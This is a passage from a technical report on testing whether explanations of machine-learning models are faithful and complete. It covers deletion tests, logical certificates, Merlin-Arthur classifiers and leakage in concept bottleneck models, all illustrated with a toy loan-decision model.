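Hooker and colleagues' solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The tester replaces the top 10%, say, with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The tester repeats this at higher percentages. Because the new network trains on altered images, the altered test images are no longer unlike its training data. A good ranking should put the most useful pixels first, so accuracy should fall faster than it does when random pixels are replaced.

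Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random rankings at finding the informative pixels. Of the methods tested, only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a map, clearly beat random rankings.

One problem with retraining is that the network being tested is no longer the one that needed explaining. The retrained network may learn to rely on a feature that the original ignored, if that feature carries the same information as a deleted one. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the deleted pixels were informative to the original, but the result is ambiguous if accuracy doesn't fall. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can even use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

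A better ROAR score does not necessarily mean a more informative explanation either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting half of each picture in a set of bird photographs without using the model. Retrained accuracy was 71% after deleting scattered random pixels and 28% after deleting one random rectangle, so the test evidently gives better scores for deleting solid patches. They also blurred the maps produced by various explanation methods. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons.

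ROAR would also miss the PT clause. Suppose a tester deletes postcode and time of day from every application and trains a new model to predict the lender's decisions. The new model can still be right about everyone except applicants with sufficient income who apply at night from a flagged postcode, so its accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. Hooker and colleagues' figure of 63.53% had a margin of 0.13 points for variation between training runs, more than ten times the size of that drop.

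Another remedy is to train the original model on inputs with missing parts, so that its training data includes deletions. Hase and colleagues did this for text classifiers, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that is trained to restore masked words, so a masked word is an ordinary input for it. Training on deletions makes deletion scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't widen the range of cases tested. The PT clause in the loan model went undetected even though all 16 of the model's inputs are natural.

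### Masks that support the wrong label

Sufficiency tests for images usually keep the highest-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey and check that the network still gives the same label. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) shows why a pass is weak evidence that those pixels produced the label. One network gave a probability of at least 0.99 to "ship" for one picture and to "bird" for another. It gave at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the ship and to "frog" for the bird. The researchers then searched for masks of the same pictures that would support these wrong labels. Averaged over masks showing anything from one pixel to the whole picture, the probability rose to about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog". Masks made for the correct labels averaged about 0.94 for "ship" and 0.90 for "bird".

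Every visible pixel in the masked image comes from the original picture, but the positions of the grey pixels can also carry a signal, so a mask can add evidence as well as remove it. If the same procedure can justify the label "frog" for a picture of a bird, its justification for "bird" is less convincing.

Gupta and colleagues therefore propose two scores. Let f be the network's probability for a label on the full image, and g its average probability for that label on the masked images. Then, apart from small thresholds that stop tiny probabilities from dominating,

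mask completeness = the smaller of g/f and 1

mask soundness = the smaller of f/g and 1.

A map is complete in this sense if the masked images support the label about as strongly as the full image does, and sound if they do not support it much more strongly. The method must produce a map for every label and is judged by its worst label on each image. Mask completeness is therefore related to sufficiency. A map can be complete without showing everything the network uses, because the test does not try other values for the greyed-out pixels.

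In one example, the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". One way of making masks scored a perfect 1 for completeness on both labels, but it raised the probability of "desktop computer" to 0.29, so its soundness was only 0.44. A stronger penalty for ragged masks lowered the lowest completeness slightly, to 0.97, and raised soundness to 0.89. Over 1,000 images, the stronger penalty also lowered average completeness, from 0.87 to 0.84, and raised average soundness, from 0.65 to 0.84.

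These scores can be gamed too. A method that returns the same mask for every label gets a good soundness score because it never searches for evidence for unlikely labels. Gupta and colleagues call their scores "a sanity check rather than a proof" that a method is safe to use.

### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

Faithfulness tests often disagree about which explanations are better. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can reverse each other's rankings even when the model and input stay the same and there is no measurement error.

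The three criteria are sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the mean squared error in predicting, from the attributions, how far the output will fall when features change, so a lower score is better.

The proof needs only one example. A model has four yes/no features, all equal to 1, and a score of 20. Deleting the first feature alone lowers the score by 12, the second by 3, the third by 2 and the fourth by 1. When only two features remain, the scores are:

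- first and second: 1
- second and third: 7
- third and fourth: 6
- first and fourth: 5.

We can compare three explanations, A, B and C, each of which gives every feature an attribution. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, we treat the two features with the highest attributions as the explanation. To measure infidelity here, we delete one feature at a time.

| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
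|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, so its infidelity is zero. But its top two features score only 1 on their own, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. B has the best sufficiency because its top two features score 7 on their own. C has the best comprehensiveness, at 19, because deleting its top two leaves the first and second features, which score 1. Each explanation is best on one criterion, and A is worst on the other two.

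Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not especially odd. The reversals occur because the features interact. The first feature matters a great deal when the other three are present, but much less when only the second is. All four features affect the output, so each of the three top-two lists omits two features the model uses. A list can therefore score highest on sufficiency or comprehensiveness and still be incomplete.

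Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" does not specify a single test, and that the choice of test has to depend on what the explanation is for. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a lender giving two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

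### What a bad score can show

The best argument for deletion tests is that they can prove an explanation wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about how a model works are useful for debugging only if a test could refute them. They complain that people often use heatmaps as aids to intuition, without making any such claim. Deletion tests turn a heatmap into a prediction that can fail. One such test, ROAR, showed that several popular methods did no better than chance at finding informative pixels, which nobody could have learned by looking at the maps.

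In the loan model, for example, the applicant with sufficient income and a good record who applies at night from the flagged postcode is refused with a score of 0. Suppose someone again offers "income and repayment record" as the explanation. Since a lower score now supports the decision, deleting the right features should raise the score. Deleting income and repayment record instead lowers it to −3, which makes the refusal firmer, and keeping only those two gives a score of 3, which is an approval. The explanation therefore fails both tests. "Postcode and time of day" passes both, because deleting them raises the score to 3 and keeping only them lowers it to −3.

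A bad score still needs checking, because black patches made good and random maps of the breast scans look equally poor. The tester also has to find the right applicant. A random sample of 1,000 applications has a 9.5% chance of including one made at night from a flagged postcode, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 applications.

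## Proofs that no other input feature matters

Logic-based explanation treats the model as a mathematical formula and proves that, as long as a few named features keep their values, no change to the others can alter the decision. This proof, called a certificate, can be checked and holds for every input in a stated set, whereas a deletion test tries only some replacements for the features that an explanation leaves out.

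### Minimal sufficient reasons

Let f(x) be the model's decision for an input x, and let S be a set of input features. Write (x_S; z) for the input that keeps x's values on the features in S and takes all other values from z. S is a *sufficient reason* for the decision if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every possible z.

The set of all features always meets this condition, so researchers look for a *minimal* sufficient reason, one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. This is also called an abductive explanation or a prime implicant explanation (*No silver bullet*, 2023).

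The loan model approves an applicant when s = 2I + R − 3PT is at least 2. For the daytime applicant from the flagged postcode (I = 1, R = 1, P = 1, T = 0), the only minimal sufficient reason is {I = 1, T = 0}. Income contributes two points and the daytime application rules out the penalty, so the score is at least 2 whatever the repayment record and postcode. "Income and repayment record" had the best possible result on both deletion tests for this applicant, but it is not a sufficient reason because the penalty would still apply if P and T were both 1.

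Under the earlier definition of completeness, the output here is the decision, the tolerance is zero, and X contains only the inputs that share the applicant's values on S. Within X, the explanation provably omits no input feature that matters.

Sufficient reasons can also distinguish between models that attributions cannot tell apart. If the same person applies at night, the real model refuses them, and the only minimal reason is {P = 1, T = 1}. The formula 2I + R − 1.5P − 1.5T gave this applicant the same attributions as the real model. But under that formula, either P = 1 or T = 1 alone guarantees a refusal, because each keeps the score at 1.5 or below.

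### Dropping features one at a time

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard algorithm, which starts with all the features in S and considers them one by one. For each feature, it uses a solver to check whether some input agrees with x on the rest of S but gets a different decision. The feature stays in S if the solver finds such an input, and is dropped for good if the solver proves that there is none. One pass is enough, since a feature that was needed while others were fixed is still needed once they can vary.

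For an applicant with I = 1, R = 1, P = 0 and T = 0, the steps are:

1. Let I vary. With I = 0 the score is 1, a refusal, so I stays.
2. Let R vary. The score is 2 or 3, so the algorithm drops R.
3. Let P vary too. T = 0 still rules out the penalty, so the algorithm drops P.
4. Let T vary too. With P = T = 1 the score is at most 0, so T stays.

The result is {I = 1, T = 0}. If the algorithm considers T before P, it returns {I = 1, P = 0} instead. Both are minimal sufficient reasons, but someone who saw only one of them might conclude that the feature it omits (the postcode in the first, the time of day in the second) is irrelevant.

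The algorithm cannot safely check P and T separately and then drop both, because the model refuses this applicant only if both change. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls such features "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical".

Minimal reasons can also differ in size. If an applicant has insufficient income (I = 0) and applies from a flagged postcode (P = 1) at night (T = 1), both {I = 0} and {P = 1, T = 1} are minimal. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal reasons, from which no feature can be removed, from cardinality-minimal reasons, which have the fewest features possible. The algorithm guarantees only a subset-minimal reason.

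### Listing every reason

One way to find all the minimal reasons uses *contrastive explanations*, which are minimal sets of features that could change the decision if they varied while the rest stayed fixed. For the daytime applicant from an unflagged postcode, they are {I} and {P, T}. *No silver bullet* describes a duality between the two kinds of explanation, in which every minimal sufficient reason contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and removing any feature would leave at least one of them unrepresented. Taking I from the first set and either P or T from the second gives {I, P} and {I, T}, the two reasons already found.

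Even a full list of explanations for one applicant may omit features that matter for other applicants. For the daytime applicant from the flagged postcode, the contrastive explanations are {I} and {T}, and neither includes the postcode. The postcode still affects the model's decisions for other applicants.

### Proving that the repayment record never matters

A *certificate of irrelevance* is a proof that changing one input never changes the decision, whatever the values of the other inputs. Proving this for the repayment record, R, requires comparing the decisions with R = 0 and R = 1 for every combination of the other three inputs. The following table covers all 16 possible applications.

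| Income | Postcode and time of day | Number of inputs | Score if R = 0 | Score if R = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 0 | P and T not both 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| I = 0 | P = T = 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 | refuse |
| I = 1 | P and T not both 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | approve |
| I = 1 | P = T = 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | refuse |

The repayment record makes no difference to the decision in any row, even though it received an attribution of 1. So {I, P, T} is a complete list of the inputs that affect the decision, but a complete list for the score must also include R.

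The certificate applies only to this exact decision rule. If the lender raised the threshold to 3, every approval would require a good repayment record.

### How the cost depends on the model

Most models have too many possible inputs to check one by one. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) work out how hard it is to answer several questions about different models. An ensemble combines the votes of many simpler models, such as decision trees or linear models. A linear model compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold.

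| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Ensemble of either | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Could changing at most d features change the decision? | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most d features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| What share of completions keeps the decision? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

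P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with their size. For a problem in NP, every "yes" has a short proof, such as a set of changes that reverses the decision. For a problem in coNP, every "no" has a short proof, such as a counterexample showing that a set of features is not sufficient, but there may be no short proof that a set is sufficient. Σ₂ᴾ covers questions of the form "is there a set that works against every possible completion?", and #P covers counting problems. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

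The algorithm above answers the first question once per feature, so it can find a minimal reason for a decision tree in polynomial time. People could also read the tree's path directly, but *No silver bullet* points out that the path can contain arbitrarily many features unnecessary to the decision.

How hard an ensemble is to explain depends more on the number of models than on their size. Ensembles of many tiny trees are hard to explain, and so are ensembles of just two linear models. If the number of trees, k, is fixed, three of the four questions can be answered in polynomial time, all except finding the smallest reason. But the running time grows roughly as mᵏ, where m is the number of leaves per tree. With ten leaves each, three trees give 1,000 combinations and 100 trees give 10¹⁰⁰. Bassan, Amir and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations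 matter.

These classes describe the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. *No silver bullet* reports that finding one minimal reason is also hard in theory for decision lists, which are ordered if-then rules, but that solvers do it efficiently in practice.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results in computer science assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was refuted in October 2026. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes/no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Aaronson (2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted this with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, formalised in Lean,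 with an algorithm that also counts the solutions.

Every entry in the table still holds, because none of them assumed ETH. The conclusion that the hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm depends on P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their running times still grow faster than any polynomial. Some finer results about ensembles with few trees assume a related conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], which is also unproved. ETH implied this conjecture, so one argument for it no longer works.

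Any lower bound that used ETH as a premise no longer stands. NP-completeness alone never showed that explaining a network must take exponential time, so anyone who drew that stronger conclusion from ETH now needs another argument.

The refutation does not make explanations any faster to compute. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

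### Verified explanations for neural networks

A neural network verifier can carry ranges of values through the layers instead of testing inputs one by one. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three inputs and two classes. They fix the second and third inputs and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. The score for the first class then lies between 15 and 22, and the score for the second between 46 and 55. The second range is entirely above the first, so the two fixed inputs guarantee the second class.

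In larger networks, the computed ranges are often wider than the true ones. They may overlap even when no input changes the decision, so the verifier has to keep a feature it could have dropped. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may list pixels that do not matter. Loose bounds therefore reduce its soundness but do not affect its completeness within the stated range of inputs.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike and adding a margin that covers the resulting error. A proof for the smaller network then also holds for the original. If the proof fails, their algorithm looks for a counterexample and tests it on the original network. If the result is still unclear, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

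Boumazouza and colleagues instead estimate how much a whole group of pixels could contribute at worst, and free the group together if the total is too small to change the decision. The table gives each method's average time per explanation, but the times are not directly comparable because the networks and computers differ.

| Method | Images | Network | Allowed change per pixel | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
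| Merging neurons | Handwritten digits | 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 2 minutes |
| Merging neurons | CIFAR-10 objects | 2 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 0.001 | 20 minutes |
| Merging neurons | Traffic signs | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 0.01 | 2.8 hours |
| Freeing groups | Traffic signs | 2 small convolutional and 2 small fully connected layers | 0.01 | 7 seconds |
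| Freeing groups | CIFAR-10 objects | ResNet-2B: 5 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 0.008 | 32 minutes |

Without merging, the traffic-sign explanations in the third row took 6.5 hours each. The last row reports what Boumazouza and colleagues say is the first formal explanation of a network of this type. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on that network. The 32-minute procedure freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, so more than half the picture remained in the explanation. ResNet-2B has a little over 100,000 weights, hundreds of times fewer than the 50-million-parameter ResNet that Gilpin and colleagues used as an example.

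The allowances in the table's fourth column seriously limit these certificates. A sufficient reason for the loan model holds whatever values the other features take, but in these image experiments the free pixels can change only slightly. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file records it in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart. An allowance of 0.01 therefore covers two levels in either direction. An allowance of 0.001 is smaller than one level, so the certificate covers no other image that such a file could store. None of these certificates would rule out a network that responds to a bright sticker in a corner where the pixels are treated as free.

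These proofs are still much more reliable than sampling. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues used a verifier to check explanations from Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that look for sufficient features by trying random replacements. Anchors took about a second per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. SIS did worse on all three.

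### Certificates that allow some error

If a full proof takes too much computation, a certificate can allow the output to change by a limited amount. For the daytime applicant from the flagged postcode, fixing I, R and T keeps the score at exactly 3. If an error of one point is acceptable, fixing I and T is enough, because the score then stays between 2 and 3.

A certificate can also allow the decision to change on a small share of completions. Suppose an explanation of the same applicant's approval fixes only I = 1. Two of the eight combinations of the other three inputs then lead to a refusal. If all eight count equally, the explanation preserves the decision 75% of the time. If they are weighted by how often they occur in real applications, the figure is 99.99%. With this weighting, a certificate that allows 1% error would accept "income" as the whole explanation and omit the PT clause.

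Calculating this share exactly is the counting problem in the last row of the complexity table, so it is not generally easier than a full proof. Sampling takes little compute but gives only statistical confidence. As with deletion tests, it would need about 30,000 random completions for a 95% chance of triggering the PT clause.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Another approach is to build a classifier whose explanations come with a guarantee. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains three programs together. A selector called Merlin receives the whole input and passes on a few features that should lead to the correct class. A classifier called Arthur receives only the selected features and outputs either a class or "don't know". A second selector, Morgana, picks features that should make Arthur output the wrong class. Arthur's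 input does not indicate which selector chose the features.

Without Morgana, the features can be useless as an explanation. Suppose pictures of boats and islands contain sea and sky equally often. Merlin could send sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur could learn this code and classify perfectly. Merlin's choice carries information about the rest of the picture, which Arthur never sees. Morgana makes the code unreliable by sending sky from a picture of a boat.

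Wäldchen and colleagues define *completeness* as the chance that Arthur is right when given Merlin's features, and *soundness* as the chance that Morgana does not trick Arthur into the wrong class. These are different from the meanings used in the rest of this report, and both can be measured on test data. Let ε_c and ε_s be the corresponding error rates, each for the worse of two classes. The theorem concerns *precision*, the average chance that another input containing the features Merlin selected belongs to the same class:

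precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B measures how unequal the class sizes are. The relative success rate, α, measures how well Morgana finds Merlin's persuasive features in inputs of the other class. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, is large when a set of features is spread across many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

A lower bound on precision also gives a lower bound on information. If H is the initial uncertainty about the class, Merlin's features carry on average at least H − H_b(precision) bits of information about the class, where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

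For example, suppose the classes are equally large, ε_c is 5% and ε_s is 1%. If κ and α are both 1, precision is at least 94%, and the features carry at least 0.67 of the one bit needed to identify the class. If κ is 50 instead, the same test results guarantee a precision of only 61% and about 0.03 bits.

To show how κ can undermine the guarantee, Wäldchen and colleagues imagine one class with six pictures, each containing a different fruit, and a second class with a single picture containing all six. Fish follow the opposite pattern. Each fruit appears once in each class, so a single fruit is no help in identifying the class. But if Arthur assigns any fruit to the first class and any fish to the second, he is wrong on only two of the 14 pictures.

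The theorem is therefore useful only if κ is not too large and α is not too small. Wäldchen and colleagues assume this but say they cannot currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the calculated bound was always below the measured precision, as expected if the assumption holds. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) apply the method to concepts instead of pixels. They note that neither quantity can in general be estimated from data, and they use the theorem to motivate their tests without calculating the bound.

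Wäldchen and colleagues used census data to show how the method can expose a hidden factor. They trained a hiring classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one feature and penalised Merlin for sending "sex". Without a soundness requirement, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier kept discriminating. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A heavier penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance.

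The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex, so Merlin could have used them to signal it. An auditor would also need a Morgana as powerful as the company's Merlin, because a weak one could make an unsound code look sound.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

All the certificates for existing models in this section are stated in terms of input features. A sufficient reason depends only on which inputs lead to which decisions, so two networks that always make the same decisions have the same sufficient reasons, even if their internal computations are quite different. Even if a verifier proves that 300 pixels fix the network's label for a traffic sign, the network could still be recognising the shape of a digit, the colour of the border or a pattern that no person would notice.

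The same problem limits proofs that a feature doesn't matter. A bank can use a solver to check whether the repayment record ever changes a decision, because the record is one of the model's inputs. Checking whether an animal classifier ever relies on the background is harder, because the background occupies different pixels in each photograph. Someone would have to define "background" mathematically before a solver could prove anything about it.

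## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

A concept bottleneck model is a network that uses a set of named concepts people chose beforehand. One part scores the input on each concept, such as "bone spurs" in a knee X-ray. Another part computes the label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone. A designer can include "background" as a concept, even though no individual pixel has that name. If the design works as intended, the scores show everything that affects the label.

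### The argument that nothing else counts

Call the part that produces the scores the concept detector, g, and the part that produces the label the label predictor, f. For an input x, the scores are ĉ = g(x) and the output is f(ĉ). Koh and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), found that such models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and wrote that the prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". The argument for completeness has two premises:

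1. Every path from the input to the label runs through the concept scores.
2. Each score carries only its own concept.

If both were true, only the named concepts could affect the label. Explanations that route a model's answer through written text depend on a similar argument.

The network's wiring guarantees the premise about paths, but it does not limit what information the scores contain. Training rewards the "bone spurs" score for predicting bone spurs and does not penalise it for also predicting other things.

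Suppose a lender trains a bottleneck model to reproduce the loan score, s = 2I + R − 3PT, using two concepts, "sufficient income" and "good repayment record". The income score takes four values:

| | Unflagged postcode | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income sufficient | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Income insufficient | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The repayment score uses the same four values, with day and night in place of the two kinds of postcode. If we round the scores to yes or no, they are always right for both concepts. But the label predictor can recover all four inputs from the decimals and compute the loan score exactly, including the PT clause. An applicant with sufficient income and a good record who applies at night from a flagged postcode gets 0.91 for both concepts and is refused the loan, and a reader would not guess from those two scores that a difference of 0.06 encodes the kind of postcode.

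This is *leakage*, where a concept score carries information that is not part of the concept. It resembles the code in which Merlin sent sea for every boat and sky for every island.

### How researchers found the leak

A *soft* bottleneck passes the scores on unchanged, and a *hard* one rounds them to 0 or 1 first. There are three common ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of an already trained detector. In joint training, both parts learn together, and a weight sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors.

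Researchers first suspected joint training, because it rewards the detector for passing on anything that helps predict the label. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues found that jointly trained models learned information about the label before the concept layer, and suggested that independent training might be the only variant that met the design's aims. They also made saliency maps for the concept "leg colour" in bird photographs, and none of the maps highlighted the leg, whether training was joint or independent. This evidence is weaker because saliency maps are themselves unreliable.

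Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every picture, so a label predictor given only the concepts should have been right half the time. They trained the concept detector first, without odd or even labels, then trained the label predictor on the detector's scores, and the predictor was right 69% of the time.

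A soft score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher score. The scores therefore contain some information about the general layout of the data, which the label predictor can use.

Another of their experiments left out a concept that the label depended on. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes/no concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two of them. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model given only the true values of those two concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept. Each score alone predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where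 guessing would give 0.5.

Rounding removes most of this kind of leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested models on synthetic data whose concepts carry no information about the label. Soft scores gave high accuracy, and hard ones lowered it to about 50%, which is chance. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even hard concepts can leak if there are enough of them, because many yes/no answers to arbitrary questions can together identify a picture fairly well.

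### Limiting what each score can carry

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It requires each score to contain its concept, and in the worst case a score could contain the entire input and still meet that requirement. They propose a further requirement, which uses mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A, and I(A; B | C) is the same quantity for someone who already knows C. If Zⱼ is the score for concept Cⱼ, and X is the input, they want

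I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0,

meaning that the score reveals nothing about the input beyond the concept.

In practice, they set a target score for each concept value, such as +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalise the detector when its scores differ from the target. They also add random noise to the scores, which hides small differences like the one between 0.97 and 0.91.

To test the method, they left some relevant factors out of the concept lists. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those factors the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts would remove. The table gives this leakage for a standard bottleneck and for the strictest version of the penalty. It also gives the accuracy of both, and of a hard bottleneck that predicts its concepts one after another.

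| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strict penalty | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strict penalty | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm scenes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
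| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape, but the concepts contained almost no information about shape. The standard model's near-perfect accuracy therefore came almost entirely from leakage. The penalty removed the leakage and, with it, most of the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest penalty left nearly all the measured leakage in place. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult for varied images.

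A low leakage figure can also be misleading. With a weaker penalty, leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, but accuracy stayed at 100%. The measure tracked the wall and floor colours, which the researchers had listed as the omitted factors, while the scores still encoded the shape.

Rare conditions are a further difficulty because mutual information is an average. In the loan example, the income score carries about 0.47 bits about the postcode, enough to register in a penalty. A code that lowers the income score only when the postcode is flagged *and* the application arrives at night would carry only 0.0015 bits, yet still convey the whole PT clause. If I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) is exactly zero for every concept, the scores are guaranteed to depend on the input only through the true concepts, but an estimate close to zero does not guarantee this for rare inputs.

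### Whether the concepts suffice for the task

Leakage concerns what the scores carry. A separate question is whether the concepts, if everyone knew their true values, would be enough to determine the label Y. Formally, they are enough if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

so that someone who knows all the concepts learns almost nothing more about the label from the input.

Neither property implies the other. I, R, P and T together determine the loan decision, but a soft score for any of them could still leak the applicant's age. Hard scores for an object's colour and size leak nothing about its shape, but they are also useless for naming the shape. Even concepts that suffice for the task may not be the ones a model uses. If income and repayment record fully determined who repays, a model could still take the postcode into account.

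There can again be dormant factors even when the input adds "almost nothing" to the information the concepts give about Y. If the concepts are income and repayment record, Y is the loan decision, and half of all applicants have sufficient income, the input adds only 0.0007 bits on average, although it decides the outcome for the applicants whom the PT clause excludes.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned sufficiency into a score for networks that already exist. They split a network into an early part Φ, which computes activations, and a later part h, which turns them into a label. A concept is a direction in the space of activations, and its score measures how far an input's activations point that way. Let v(x) be the list of concept scores. The *completeness score* is

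η = ( sup_r P[h(r(v(x))) = y] − a ) / ( P[h(Φ(x)) = y] − a ).

Here r is any function that estimates the activations from the concept scores, and sup_r selects the best one. In practice, the researchers train a small network as r. The numerator is the accuracy possible from the concept scores alone, minus the accuracy a of random guessing. The denominator is the full network's accuracy, also minus a. The ratio is 1 if the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy and 0 if they allow only random guessing.

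Yeh and colleagues give an example in which a list that omits one concept scores 0. The model outputs 1 if an odd number of its m yes/no concepts are true, and each concept is true half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output.

The loan model gives the opposite result. "Income" alone predicts 99.995% of decisions, so η is (0.99995 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9999, even though the PT clause and both of its inputs are missing. The score measures how many decisions can still be predicted after an omission. To establish completeness in the sense used here, it would need to count the omitted factors.

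Leakage can also inflate η. Because the concept scores are continuous, r can use any information encoded in their decimal places. With the leaky income and repayment scores above, η would be exactly 1.

### Random concepts that work almost as well

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many newer models take their concept scores from CLIP, a network that turns both images and phrases into lists of numbers. A concept's score is the similarity between the image's list and the phrase's list, so the model needs no concept labels. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) tested how much the meaning of the phrases contributes.

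They state a proposition about concepts represented by random lists of numbers. Suppose each image is a list of d numbers, and a linear rule can separate the classes. Once the number of random concepts reaches some fixed multiple of d, a linear rule can, with high probability, still separate the classes using only the concept scores. This is because each score gives one linear equation in the d unknown numbers, and d independent equations are enough to solve for all of them. A large enough bottleneck therefore passes the whole image representation through, whatever its concepts are named.

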